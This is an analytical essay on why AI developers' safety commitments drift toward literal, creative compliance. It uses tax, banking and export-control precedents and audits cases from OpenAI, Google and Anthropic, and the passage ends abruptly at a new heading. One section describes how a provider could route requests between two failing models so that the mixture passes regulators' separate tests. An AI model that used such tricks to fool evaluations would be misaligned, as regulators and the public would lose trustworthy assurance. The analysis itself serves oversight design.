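# Why AI safety commitments drift toward literal compliance, and how to regulate the structure instead

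## What literal compliance means and which AI safety promises are at issue

Literal compliance means doing only what the words of an obligation require, whether or not that serves the obligation's purpose. Scholars of tax and accounting have studied the problem for decades. It now matters for artificial intelligence too, because frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, have published many safety promises, and legislators have begun to turn some of them into law.

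An invented case illustrates the basic pattern. A company has a duty to test every model for dangerous capabilities "before release". It finishes training a model in January, and its engineers then use the model every day to write code and run experiments, giving it access to the company's servers. In September the company runs the tests, and a week later it opens the model to customers. The company tested the model before release, as the duty required, but only after using it untested for eight months.

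Whether anything went wrong depends on what the duty was for. If its drafters worried only about customers misusing the model, the duty worked, because no customer could reach the model before September. If they also worried that the model might break into other systems or be stolen, the duty left eight months uncovered. The company's lawyers may have noticed that the word "release" didn't cover internal use and used that gap, or nobody there may have thought about internal use at all.

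The gap is realistic. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party and deals with internal use in separate provisions (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025).

### Four responses to law

In *When Compliance Is Not the Solution but the Problem* (2001), the socio-legal scholar Doreen McBarnet distinguished four responses to a tax bill. In committed compliance, people pay willingly. In capitulative compliance, they complain but pay. Non-compliance includes inventing expenses or taking undeclared cash out of the country. In creative compliance, people with enough money or know-how have lawyers rework the legal form of what they do, so that they can claim it falls outside a costly law or inside a favourable one.

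In one of her examples, when the United Kingdom moved to charge value added tax on domestic fuel, some institutions, including university residences, sold their boilers to a separate company but kept them in the basement. The company bought the fuel, reclaimed the tax as a business, and sold hot water, which was not taxed, back to the institution. The government therefore collected no tax, though the buildings were as warm as before.

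Capitulative compliance, by contrast, does the policy no harm, since grudging taxpayers pay as much as willing ones. Likewise, an AI developer that resents a testing duty but carries it out properly should still achieve what the duty was meant to achieve. Creative compliance is the troublesome response, and it is also hard to punish. An agency that finds plain non-compliance can move to sanctions, but if it finds creative compliance it must first defeat the claim that the arrangement is lawful. On McBarnet's account, nobody can say whether the arrangement is lawful until a court has ruled, and many such claims succeed only because no one contests them. Even a company that loses in court keeps some protection because it argued about the law's meaning rather than ignoring the law, so a tax scheme can fail without anyone calling it fraud.

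McBarnet drew on in-depth interviews with lawyers, accountants and regulators, mostly in the United Kingdom and Australia. The interviews are good evidence of how creative compliance works, and she reports that household-name companies used it routinely. The interviews do not measure how often it succeeds, and none of them concern AI.

AI safety promises differ from tax law in two ways that matter when applying McBarnet's account. Many of the promises are voluntary, so a court may never rule on whether a company kept one, leaving journalists, researchers and the company itself to argue about it. A developer can also rewrite its own safety policy, which a taxpayer cannot do with the tax code. McBarnet's four responses don't include rewriting the rules, so judging AI promises requires slightly different categories.

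### Kept, broken, met only in words, or revised

Suppose the company in the invented case made its promise in a published policy, and the promise was meant to cover risks both inside and outside the company. Four things could then happen.

- The company tests the model in January, before its engineers start using it. It has kept the promise.
- The company opens the model to customers in September and tests it in October. It has broken the promise.
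- The company uses the model internally from January, tests it in September and then releases it. It has met the promise only in its words.
- The company publishes a new policy in August under which it will test models within a month after release, and then acts on the new terms. It has openly revised the promise.

Two tests separate these outcomes. The first is whether the conduct fit the wording in force at the time. The second is whether it controlled the underlying effect, meaning the conduct or risk the obligation was meant to control. A promise met only in its words passes the first test and fails the second. Creative compliance means deliberately arranging matters to get that result.

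Open revision is neither a breach nor creative compliance, though it can leave the public with less protection than either. The order of events determines whether a company has revised its promise or broken it. If the company releases the model untested in September and changes its policy in November, it has broken its promise and then amended it.

A promise can disappoint because it was broken, met only in its words, or revised, and each case needs a different remedy. Enforcement can deal with a breach, but it does little about the other two. If a promise was met only in its words, someone has to redraft the text. If it was revised, the issue is who may change the text and on what notice. Outsiders will often struggle to tell these cases apart, because the date on which engineers began using a model is usually not public, even though the release date is, and a voluntary promise may never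 state its purpose.

### Five forms of obligation

Obligations also differ in what they fix in advance and what they leave open. Five forms matter here, each with an example from real AI promises or laws.

- A rule has content that its drafters fix precisely before anyone acts. Under the RAISE Act, New York's law on frontier AI, a developer has 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, according to the text in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*.
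- A principle is a broad obligation, and someone judges later how it applies to a case. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before the company deploys a model with certain dangerous capabilities. The passage appears in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by an organisation that evaluates AI models.
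- An outcome-based obligation is a duty to achieve or avoid a result, and the company chooses the method. A duty to ensure that models do not hack into other systems would have this form. That aim appears in the White House Accord of September 2026, which Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, described.
- A management-based obligation is a duty to plan, document and run an internal process for controlling a risk. SB 53 has this form where it requires large developers to write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk.
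- A structural obligation concerns which entities the duty covers, who holds decision rights, who is personally answerable and who checks. The Accord's call for an independent board-level committee to review a company's controls is an example.

Most instruments mix these forms. SB 53 relies largely on a management duty, but a rule limits that duty to companies above a fixed revenue threshold. The framework a company writes to satisfy the law may consist mostly of principles.

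### What a safety framework contains

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on how it will assess and reduce severe risks from its models. METR introduced the idea in 2023, and by December 2025 it counted twelve companies that had published one: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and Nvidia.

A typical framework centers on a company's promise to put certain protections in place if a model becomes able to do a certain dangerous thing. The condition that brings this duty into force is the trigger. In the version of Anthropic's policy that METR reviewed, one trigger was a model's ability to significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

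Some safeguards protect a model's weights from theft. The weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone would need them to copy it. Other safeguards restrict who may use the model or what it will do for them.

The third part is a decision process, which sets out when the company tests, who judges the results and who may approve a release. At OpenAI, for example, an internal advisory group reviews and approves the company's descriptions of how a model could lead to severe harm, and the company uses those descriptions when setting its triggers.

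Safeguards triggered by a model's capabilities still depend on when someone tests the model. A capability trigger looks safer than the word "release" in the invented case, since a model has its capabilities whether or not customers can reach it. But a model could pass the threshold in January, and the company might not know to apply the safeguards until a test in September. The timing of tests therefore matters as much as the threshold, and METR found commitments on the timing or frequency of testing in nine of the twelve frameworks.

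In METR's other counts, all twelve frameworks include some restriction on deployment, some form of accountability and some provision for updating the policy. Nine set out capability thresholds, nine give conditions for halting a deployment, and eight give conditions for halting development. So every company kept a way to change its promises, while four (Naver, Cohere, Amazon and xAI) gave no condition under which they would stop developing a model. The counts record only whether a topic appears in the text, not how strict the wording is or whether the company follows it.

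### The promises and laws

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, February 2026) found that most efforts to manage AI risk were still voluntary, though a few jurisdictions had begun to write some practices into law. The main instruments are listed below in order of date.

- **July and September 2023: White House voluntary commitments.** Seven companies signed in July and eight more in September, according to a White House fact sheet that the Longterm Wiki reproduces. The commitments cover only those companies and carry no penalty of their own.
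- **September 2023 onwards: company safety frameworks.** Each covers the company that published it. A framework is voluntary unless a law requires the company to follow it.
- **May 2024: Frontier AI Safety Commitments.** Sixteen companies agreed at the AI Seoul Summit to publish frameworks, and METR counted four more that joined later. These commitments are voluntary too.
- **July 2025: the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice.** It covers companies that choose to sign. Signing is optional, but the Code is a way of showing compliance with the EU AI Act, which is enforceable law and binds model providers whether they sign or not.
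- **September 2025: California's SB 53.** Its main duties bind companies that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, had revenues above $500 million in the previous year. The law took effect on 1 January 2026, and the state's Attorney General can seek civil penalties, as the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025) explained when the governor signed it.
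- **December 2025: New York's RAISE Act.** It uses the same two size tests. The governor signed an amended version in March 2026, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The Attorney General can sue for civil penalties, but the Act gives private citizens no right to do so.
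- **September 2026: the White House Accord on Super Intelligence.** OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed this one-page pact, which President Trump called "morally binding", as Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reported. Duball noted that the White House announced no way of enforcing it. In December the companies accepted a first set of deadlines, but the pledges remain voluntary, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

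The line between voluntary and binding commitments is less clear than this list suggests. SB 53 and the RAISE Act both require a large developer to comply with its own safety framework. An Attorney General can therefore enforce what a company first wrote as a promise, while the company continues to write the text. Tax law has no close parallel to this arrangement, which gives developers a reason to write carefully and perhaps also to promise less.

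### The order of the work

When someone drafts or judges an AI safety obligation, their early choices limit the later ones. The first step is to identify the effect the obligation should control and the other arrangements that could produce the same effect. A drafter who starts from existing wording is likely to inherit its gaps. The next step is to examine which published promises companies have kept, evaded or rewritten.

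The next step is to decide whether to use precise rules or broad principles, whether a duty to achieve a result can work for risks of this kind, and which duties should apply to the company's structure. After that, someone has to decide who checks the company, who pays the checkers, how to write the purpose into the text, and how to control later amendments. The current laws and agreements can then be assessed clause by clause, along with how much the evidence supports.

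No study directly compares the five forms of obligation on AI developers. Most of what researchers know comes from tax, accounting, banking and environmental regulation, so each lesson needs to be checked against the ways AI could differ.

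## Start from the effect to be controlled, then look for substitutes

Regulators usually have to write rules about things an inspector can see, such as a contract clause, a type of payment or a figure in the accounts. The thing a rule names is its visible instrument. A company can often get the same underlying effect through another arrangement, called a substitute. Creative compliance is largely a search for cheap substitutes, and it tends to run in a loop.

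1. A regulator writes a rule about a visible instrument.
2. The company still wants the underlying effect, and the rule has made only one route to it more expensive.
3. The company's advisers find the cheapest substitute.
4. The regulator notices and adds words to cover it.
5. The advisers read the new words, learn what the next substitute has to avoid, and go back to step 3.

McBarnet describes how British employers and employees both paid national insurance contributions on wages, but at one time paid none on shares. Financial firms therefore began paying part of people's salaries as large bonuses in shares, which staff could turn into cash at once. When the government extended the charge to payment in any "traded commodity on a recognised exchange", firms switched to fine wine, which staff could also sell immediately but which no recognised exchange traded. The amendment had practically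 specified what the next substitute should be, something valuable and easy to sell that wasn't traded on a recognised exchange.

### Gaps, exemptions and thresholds

According to McBarnet, advisers use three features of a rule's text. The first is a gap, where the text doesn't mention what the company wants to do, as with fine wine. The second is an exemption, where the text excludes some activity and the company reshapes its own activity to fit the exclusion. The third is a precise definition or threshold, which lets a company see exactly how far it can go. The "orphan subsidiary", which British companies used widely in the 1980s, depended on precise thresholds.

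Company law required a parent company to include its subsidiaries' profits, losses, assets and debts in its group accounts, so that investors could see everything it controlled. Under the Companies Act 1985, company B was a subsidiary of company A if A owned more than half of B's equity capital or controlled who sat on B's board.

Suppose A wanted to borrow heavily for a risky takeover without showing the debt. It could set up B with equal amounts of ordinary and preference shares, keep the ordinary shares and have its bank take the preference shares. Each side would appoint half the directors, but A's directors would have two votes each and the bank's directors one. With six directors, A's side would have six votes and the bank's side three.

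| | Company A | A's bank | Did this make B a subsidiary? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of equity | 50% | 50% | No, A needed more than 50% |
| Directors appointed | 3 | 3 | No, A chose only half the board |
| Votes on the board | 6 | 3 | The Act had no test for votes |

A could win every vote, and B's debts stayed out of A's accounts.

Enforcement had helped create this device. In 1981 the authorities successfully prosecuted directors for including a company in their group accounts that they said they effectively controlled but had not fully acquired. The Department of Trade then stated that companies must stick strictly to the legal definitions. Companies later cited the case and the statement to argue that the law required them to leave orphan subsidiaries out. When Parliament adopted a broader definition in 1989, based on who actually exercised control, some companies formed 50-50 joint ventures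 and claimed that neither partner controlled them.

These cases show how substitution works, but not how much of a rule's effect it undoes. Two bodies of research on banking come closer to measuring that.

### The cap on bankers' bonuses

After the financial crisis of 2007–08, many regulators believed that large bonuses had encouraged bankers to take excessive risks. From 2014 the European Union limited bankers' variable pay, mostly bonuses, to 100% of their fixed pay, or 200% if shareholders approved. The rule did not limit total pay.

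That made the substitute easy to find. Suppose a banker has a salary of 100 and a bonus of 500. Under the 200% limit, the bonus can't exceed 200, so total pay falls from 600 to 300. If the bank adds an "allowance" of 100, paid in monthly installments, and classifies it as fixed pay, fixed pay rises to 200, the permitted bonus rises to 400, and total pay returns to 600.

Banks did something very similar with "role-based allowances". The European Banking Authority, which coordinates the EU's bank supervisors, reported that 39 institutions counted these allowances as fixed pay (EBA, 2014). Most of the allowances it examined failed its tests for fixed pay, mainly because the bank could change or withdraw them at will. The EBA told national supervisors to make banks reclassify them.

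In a follow-up report based on answers gathered by May 2015, the EBA found that several supervisors had made banks change their practices. One Belgian institution had been reviewing its allowances each year to make sure they met the limits on variable pay. Supervisors had also found new kinds of awards put forward as fixed pay. One institution was awarding "share appreciation rights" that depended partly on performance, and another was matching the shares its staff bought, with awards that management could cut.

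Sakalauskaite and Harris (2022), in *Measuring the effects of bank remuneration rules*, studied pay at six major UK banks between 2014 and 2019, using regulatory data on material risk-takers, the staff whose decisions can significantly affect a bank's safety. They compared people whose bonuses had reached 175–200% of fixed pay with similar colleagues further from the limit. In the following year, fixed pay grew about 5% more for those near the limit, mostly through role-based allowances. They found no statistically significant slowdown in total pay growth.

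The switch may also have weakened other protections. Banks had to defer part of each bonus, pay part of it in shares, and be able to reclaim it if they later discovered losses or misconduct. They paid allowances in cash, with no such conditions. But only about 4% of the staff in the sample were near the 200% limit, so the direct effect on the banks' costs was probably small.

The cap was supposed to reduce risk-taking by changing how executives were paid. In an early draft of their study, Colonnello, Koetter and Wagner (2019) described data on every executive director at 45 large banks in 14 EU countries from 2010 to 2016. They compared executives whose contracts exceeded the cap in 2013 with those whose contracts already complied, and found no significant change in the pay an affected executive could expect. In the published version, *Compensation Regulation in Banking* (2023), they found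 no reduction in risk-taking by banks, though they called this evidence "only suggestive".

The United Kingdom dropped the cap in October 2023. *How Removing Limits on Bankers’ Incentive Pay Affects Bank Risk and Value* (2025), a CLS Blue Sky Blog post by four University of Houston researchers, reports that in 2024 the ratio of variable to fixed pay for top managers at UK banks rose 76.2% relative to EU banks, which were still under the cap. The rise was almost three times larger at banks that had relied heavily on variable pay in 2013, so nearly a decade of regulation had not changed their preference for it.

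This result also suggests that allowances were an imperfect substitute for bonuses, since otherwise banks would have had little reason to switch back. Total pay for top managers also rose about 17% relative to EU banks, so the cap, though weakened by literal compliance, may still have held pay down somewhat, perhaps by limiting competition for staff.

### Conduits that left the risk with the banks

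Capital rules make banks fund part of their lending with shareholders' money, so that shareholders absorb losses first. A bank that passes its loans on to outside investors can hold less capital, because the investors now bear the risk. *Securitization without risk transfer* (Acharya, Schnabl and Suarez, 2013) showed that before the 2007–08 crisis, banks found a way to hold less capital while keeping the risk.

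A bank would set up a conduit, a separate company whose only purpose was to hold financial assets. The conduit bought assets that typically ran for three to five years and paid for them by selling short-term debt, usually of 30 days or less. It had to keep selling new debt to repay the old. The debt was bought mainly by money market funds, which wanted a very safe investment, so the bank guaranteed repayment.

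The type of guarantee determined how much capital the bank needed. US regulators treated a "credit guarantee" as if the bank had kept the assets on its own books. A "liquidity guarantee" was supposed to cover only a temporary shortage of cash, and it lapsed if the conduit's assets were in default. At first it required no capital, and a 2004 rule raised the requirement to one-tenth of the normal amount. Under that rule, a bank that had to hold $8 against $100 of loans on its books needed only 80 cents for the same loans in a conduit with a liquidity guarantee.

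Banks then defined "default" so that it would almost never happen before the debt matured. The definition usually depended on a slow-moving measure, such as the share of borrowers behind on their payments, while the debt matured within days or weeks. When bad news arrived, investors could stop renewing, and the bank had to repay them in full. The guarantee therefore covered nearly all of the credit risk, although regulators classified it as covering none.

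Acharya and colleagues collected data on nearly every conduit from 2001 to 2009. At the start of 2007, conduits had about $1.24 trillion of this debt outstanding. Liquidity guarantees covered 61% of it and credit guarantees 13%. Large banks with lower ratios of equity to assets issued more of the debt with liquidity guarantees, but the ratio made no difference to how much they issued without that capital advantage. This pattern suggests that the capital rules were an important motive.

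Investors stopped renewing the debt in August 2007. Only 2.5% of the debt outstanding that July had defaulted by the end of 2008, and every investor with a liquidity guarantee was repaid in full. The banks bore most of the losses, which were estimated at $68 billion to $204 billion, assuming the assets lost 5–15% of their value.

Spain and Portugal did not allow the capital reduction for liquidity guarantees, and banks based there did not sponsor conduits. This comparison between countries can't rule out other explanations, but it fits the idea that substitutes disappear when they stop being cheap.

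### Why a bigger fine may not help

An example with invented numbers shows why the price of the substitute matters so much. Suppose real compliance costs a company 100 and a substitute costs 10. There is a 20% chance that the authorities will catch the company, defeat its legal arguments and impose a penalty of 50. The expected penalty is 0.2 × 50 = 10, so the expected cost of evasion is 10 + 10 = 20, and a company that cares only about money will evade rather than spend 100 on complying.

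To deter it through the penalty alone, the regulator needs a penalty *F* such that 10 + 0.2*F* > 100, so *F* must exceed 450, which is nine times the original penalty. The regulator could instead widen the duty so that the easy substitutes also count as violations and the cheapest one left costs 95.

| Change | Cost of substitute | Expected penalty | Total cost of evasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 10 | 20 |
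| The authorities always catch and penalise the company | 10 | 50 | 60 |
| Penalty rises to 450 | 10 | 90 | 100 |
| Wider duty, original penalty | 95 | 10 | 105 |

Even if punishment were certain, the original penalty would fail, because 60 is less than 100. The wider duty works without changing the penalty or the chance of getting caught.

The margin in the last row is small, and a company with compliance costs of 110 would still choose the substitute. Real companies also care about their reputations, and some comply because they agree with the rule. But a 20% chance of a penalty may be too high an estimate, given how often creative compliance goes unchallenged.

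A wider duty can also catch companies that have done nothing wrong. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (Singh, Rodemann and colleagues, 2026) gives a mathematical version of this problem for regulators who can test an AI service only from the outside. Suppose, to simplify, that a service must average at least 60 on each of two tests. One model scores 40 and 100, and another scores 100 and 40, so both fail. A provider that sends each request to one of them at random averages 70 on both tests and passes, without improving either model.

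The regulator could prevent this by rejecting any result that a mixture of failing models could produce, but that would also reject an honest provider whose single model scores 70 on both. Singh and colleagues proved that a regulator in this position can exclude every non-compliant provider without excluding any compliant one only if any mixture of failing results also fails. A checklist of separate tests usually doesn't meet that condition. Their result is theoretical and doesn't measure how often providers try this.

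### What remained after OpenAI dropped a clause

OpenAI's exit agreements show how the method applies to an AI company. In May 2024, Vox published documents OpenAI had given to departing staff. In one letter, OpenAI told them to sign a release within 60 days to keep their vested units, the stakes in the company they had already earned. The exit terms barred them from criticising OpenAI for the rest of their lives, according to a Vox passage quoted in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*.

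OpenAI quickly retreated, telling former employees on 23 May that it had not cancelled any vested units and would not do so, whether or not they had signed (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses*, 2024). It also released most of them from the ban on criticism, except, according to a company statement in Quartz, where both sides had promised not to disparage each other.

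People had objected to the clause because it let OpenAI make criticism expensive for former employees by cancelling their equity. That threat was mostly over, but OpenAI could also make criticism expensive by stopping them from selling their equity. Its shares did not trade on a stock exchange, so staff depended heavily on sales the company organised.

OpenAI's promise not to cancel vested units didn't limit its control over those sales. Its rules let it decide who could take part. Former employees typically sold months after current ones, as CNBC reported in June 2024, and the company could exclude them from rounds in which staff donated shares to charity. In earlier sales, it had also penalised former employees who joined competitors, according to Fortune (2024).

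One former employee saw the gap and asked OpenAI in late May whether it would exclude current or former staff from share sales "under any circumstances" (CNBC, 2024). A spokesperson told CNBC that all "eligible" current and former employees had been offered the same price in the past, regardless of where they worked or what they had signed, and that the company didn't expect this to change. The answer left open who would be eligible.

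Later in June, OpenAI changed its policy so that current and former employees could participate equally in stock sales, according to CNBC's *OpenAI walks back controversial stock sale policies* (2024). The following year, a planned sale of about $6 billion in shares included both groups, as Clark reported in *OpenAI staffers to sell $6 billion in stock to SoftBank, other investors* (2025). OpenAI later allowed both groups to donate shares, according to Field's *OpenAI Allows Employees to Donate Equity to Charity After Policy Change*.

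None of these reports shows that OpenAI blocked a sale to punish a critic, or that it kept its power over sales for that purpose. It would be unfair to call keeping that power creative compliance, because OpenAI already had it before the controversy. Still, for about a month after giving up one form of leverage over former staff, OpenAI kept a close substitute. The June change dealt with that, although a company can revise a sales policy more easily than it can take back a written promise to each former employee.

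### Training-compute thresholds

SB 53 and the RAISE Act use a threshold of 10^26 computing operations as a proxy for what a model can do. Legislators are worried about those capabilities but can't easily write them into a definition, and developers can estimate how much computation they used.

*The Governance Misspecification Problem*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, describes the risk. It uses "governance misspecification" to mean that a legal rule relies on a proxy that fails to serve the rule's purpose. The rule may cover too little, too much, or both.

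Their closest precedent is US export controls on supercomputers in the 1990s. The government wanted to keep powerful machines away from countries that might use them to design missiles or nuclear weapons. In 1991 it defined a supercomputer as one that could exceed 195 million theoretical operations per second. As ordinary computers got faster, the government raised the threshold six times, to 85,000 million by the end of 2000. By then buyers could also link many uncontrolled computers into a cluster that outperformed most supercomputers, but the government kept using the measure until 2006.

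That threshold became outdated without anyone evading the rule, whereas Nvidia deliberately redesigned its AI chips to comply with export controls. In October 2022 the United States began requiring licences to export certain advanced chips to China. Nvidia modified its A100 and H100 chips and sold the new versions, the A800 and H800, in China. The Commerce Department then restricted those too. The Commerce Secretary, Gina Raimondo, warned that if companies redesigned a chip around a particular line, "I'm going to control it the very next day," though the first round of rule, redesign and new restriction had taken a year.

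A training-compute threshold could fail in either way. Computing power has become cheaper, and developers have learned to get the same performance from less computation. The Institute cites an image-classification task where training a model to 93% accuracy cost $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. As these trends continue, a fixed threshold will cover more models that are harmless and miss more that are dangerous.

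A developer could also try to stay below the threshold. It might train a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one, or shift computation from training the model to answering questions with it. Whether that would work depends on how each law counts operations. But for a company competing to build the most capable model, limiting its training could set it back far more than writing a safety framework would. Evasion looks more attractive for a company slightly behind the frontier, which might reach a dangerous capability with fewer than 10^26 operations. For the leading developers, outdated thresholds are probably a bigger problem than evasion. One response is to attach duties to the company as a whole, so that less depends on which model crosses the threshold.

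*When Firms Learn to Game the Rules* (He, 2026) uses a computer simulation to explore whether making a legal limit more precise also encourages companies to operate close to it. Each simulated market had 80 firms, which chose repeatedly among seven strategies ranging from doing more than the law required to openly breaking it. The firms learned from their profits and copied successful competitors. The simulation ran 30 times for each type of regulation, with 240 periods per run, and recorded the share of firms whose actual conduct fell just inside the legal limit.

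That share was 36.7% under vague, unchanging rules and 41.1% under precise, machine-readable ones. The model's index of consumer harm was also higher under the precise rules, at 0.202 compared with 0.175. Regularly updating the precise rules reduced harm slightly, to 0.194, but did not reliably reduce crowding. He then partly randomised the audits and added a check on actual harm, keeping the expected number of audits the same. Crowding fell to 38.0% and harm to 0.177. Most of the reduction in harm came from the check on harm, since removing it raised the index to about 0.197.

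He chose each strategy's cost and harm himself and assumed that firms would copy one another more readily when rules were precise, rather than estimating any of this from real firms. When he made only the regulator's measurements more precise and left out the other assumed effects, crowding was 37.6%, close to the result under vague rules. The simulation therefore shows that his combined assumptions are enough to produce crowding, but not whether they describe AI developers or how large the effect would be. The simulated firms also choose from a fixed set of strategies, so they can't invent a new substitute, as the firms that paid their staff in wine did.

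### A procedure for drafters

A drafter can look for substitutes before a company's lawyers do. The procedure has three steps.

1. State the underlying effect in a sentence that doesn't mention the visible instrument.
2. List every practical way to produce that effect, including ways that nobody uses yet.
3. Mark which of them the proposed text covers.

Suppose the aim of the earlier duty to test models "before release" is to prevent anyone from putting a model to work before the company knows whether it could cause severe harm. The list might look like this.

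| How an untested model could come into use | Does "before release" cover it? |
|---|---|
| The company opens the model to the public | Yes |
| The company's own engineers use it to write and run code | No |
| A business partner gets early access under a private contract | Unclear |
| The company tests a model, trains it further and puts the new version into the same product | Only if "model" includes later versions |
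| The company gives a tested model new tools, such as control of its servers | No |
| An affiliate trains and uses the model | Only if the duty binds affiliates |

Drafters should ask people who have worked at a developer to suggest rows, since they will probably think of more than a legislator would. Drafters can then estimate how easily the company could adopt the substitute in each uncovered row, and rank those rows from easiest to hardest. Internal use should come first because it takes almost no extra effort, since engineers want to use a new model anyway.

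The drafter might then require testing "before anyone uses the model, inside or outside the company". But someone has to use a model to test it, so the rule needs an exemption. If the exemption covers "research", a company could describe months of ordinary engineering work as research. An exemption for named testers, for a fixed number of days and with no access to the company's other systems, would be much harder to misuse this way.

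## Check whether published safety promises were kept, evaded or rewritten

Drafters can learn from companies' past promises only if they know whether those promises were kept, evaded or rewritten. People who disagree about whether a company kept a promise may be reading different versions of it. Four steps help settle such disputes.

1. Fix the dated text. Find the version in force on the day the company acted, which may differ from the one on its website now.
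2. Find the trigger. Work out what had to happen before the duty applied, and who decides whether it has happened.
3. Find evidence of what the company did, and note where it came from. A company's own statement is weaker evidence than a record outsiders can check, and silence doesn't prove a breach.
4. Classify the result. The company kept the promise, broke it, met it only in its words or openly revised it. If the evidence runs out, leave the case open.

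Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, called for evaluations every three months, for example. When Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy in October 2024, one of the shortfalls it found was a round of evaluations completed three days late (Anthropic, 2026). The text and trigger are clear and the company admitted the delay, so it broke that term. It then openly revised the policy to extend the interval to six months.

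The late tests probably did no harm, and Anthropic wrote that the extra days made them better. Some evaluations also left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, such as having it reason step by step. This mattered more to the policy's purpose because the results could have understated what the model could do, though Anthropic judged that risk to be low. The classification therefore shows whether a company followed the text of its policy, not how serious a lapse was.

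### What the scorecards measure

Sixteen companies signed the White House commitments of 2023, the last being Apple in July 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all of them. It divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company had a programme to detect insider threats. A company earned a point if its own documents, published by the end of 2024, showed that it had done what the question described, and leaks and news reports didn't count.

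The sixteen companies scored 53% on average, ranging from 13% for Apple to 83% for OpenAI. The weakest area was the security of model weights, which was scored on three questions. The average there was 17%, and eleven companies scored zero.

A zero means the researchers found no adequate published evidence; the company may still have protected its weights. Apart from the commitment on public reporting, the companies never promised to publish what they did, and they may have good reasons to keep security arrangements private. Some signatories develop few models of their own, so the commitment to protect weights hardly applies to them.

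Scoring companies on what they disclose can itself reward literal compliance. Suppose company A publishes a page describing its cybersecurity, its insider-threat programme and its limits on access to model weights, but runs all three badly. Company B runs all three well and publishes nothing. A scores 100% on weight security and B scores 0%. B can catch up most easily by publishing a page, and the score gives A no reason to improve its security.

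Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments specify what evidence would show they were fulfilled, and that the public be able to verify it. Specifying the evidence would make scoring easier, but A would also know exactly what to write, so only verification would expose the difference between A and B.

In December 2025, SaferAI, a French non-profit, graded twelve companies' safety frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other safety-critical industries. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%, and a company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored only 52%. These grades go further than METR's counts of topics, but they measure what companies wrote, so a company could raise its grade by rewriting its framework.

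Low scores on either scorecard are useful mainly for deciding what to ask a company. To learn whether a promise changed anything, a researcher needs to measure the underlying effect without relying on what the company chooses to publish.

### What researchers found in the chemical industry

Researchers had such a measure for Responsible Care, a programme that the US chemical industry's trade association set up in the late 1980s. The industry's reputation had collapsed after a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984. Members promised to follow codes of good practice on pollution, safety and dealings with local communities, but for more than a decade they did not need outside certification that they were doing so.

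US law required chemical plants to report their toxic releases whether or not their owners had joined Responsible Care, the industry's self-regulation program, so researchers could compare members with non-members. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) found that members were reducing their pollution more slowly than non-members.

That comparison doesn't rule out that firms with harder pollution problems were more likely to join. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (2013), tried to correct for this, using data on more than 3,000 plants from 1988 to 2001. They estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16% relative to comparable plants outside the programme.

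One possible explanation is that membership improved a firm's reputation whether or not the firm cut pollution, which weakened the pressure to cut it. The pollution figures can't confirm that firms had this motive.

As with early Responsible Care, companies write the standards in AI safety frameworks and mostly check themselves, but some laws now make AI companies follow their own frameworks. The chemical studies show that membership of a voluntary scheme is poor evidence of good conduct, though it would be a stretch to predict from them that frameworks make AI more dangerous. AI also has no equivalent of the pollution data. Severe AI accidents are rare, and a company can run large risks for years without one.

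### Releases that turned on a label

Google opened Gemini 2.5 Pro to users in March 2025 and called the release "experimental". It did not publish a model card, the document that reports a model's safety tests, until mid-April. By then anyone with a free account could use the model. Google told the news site TechCrunch that it had held back the card because the release was experimental.

Google had signed the White House commitments of July 2023, under which companies were to report on significant new public releases. Wang and colleagues note that the commitments covered models more powerful than the industry frontier at that time. Google was promoting Gemini 2.5 Pro as its most intelligent model, so the model was very probably covered.

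The case depends on whether an "experimental" release is a public one. If it is, Google reported about three weeks late. If it isn't, Google kept the promise only literally, because members of the public were using the model without the information the report should have given them. The label didn't change who could use the model, but it may have had an ordinary product purpose, such as warning users to expect faults, so the case doesn't prove creative compliance.

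OpenAI's GPT-4.1 looks similar at first. The company released it to software developers on 14 April 2025 without a system card (OpenAI's term for a model card), saying that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model. Critics objected that OpenAI was exempting a widely used product just by not calling it "frontier".

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is dated 15 April, the day after the release, so nobody can use its wording to show that the release broke a promise. But it does show a better way to define which deployments a promise covers. Its general test is whether a new or updated deployment has a plausible chance of reaching a dangerous capability that existing safeguards don't address. It lists "every frontier model" that OpenAI plans to deploy externally only as an example. A company can't escape that test by renaming a model, although an internal OpenAI group decides unclear cases.

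GPT-4.1 would probably have fallen outside both that test and the White House commitments. Two days after GPT-4.1, OpenAI released a stronger model, o3, with a system card. On the available evidence, OpenAI broke no promise by releasing GPT-4.1 without one. The missing card probably left a smaller gap than Google's delay did, because GPT-4.1 was not the most capable model of its time.

### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

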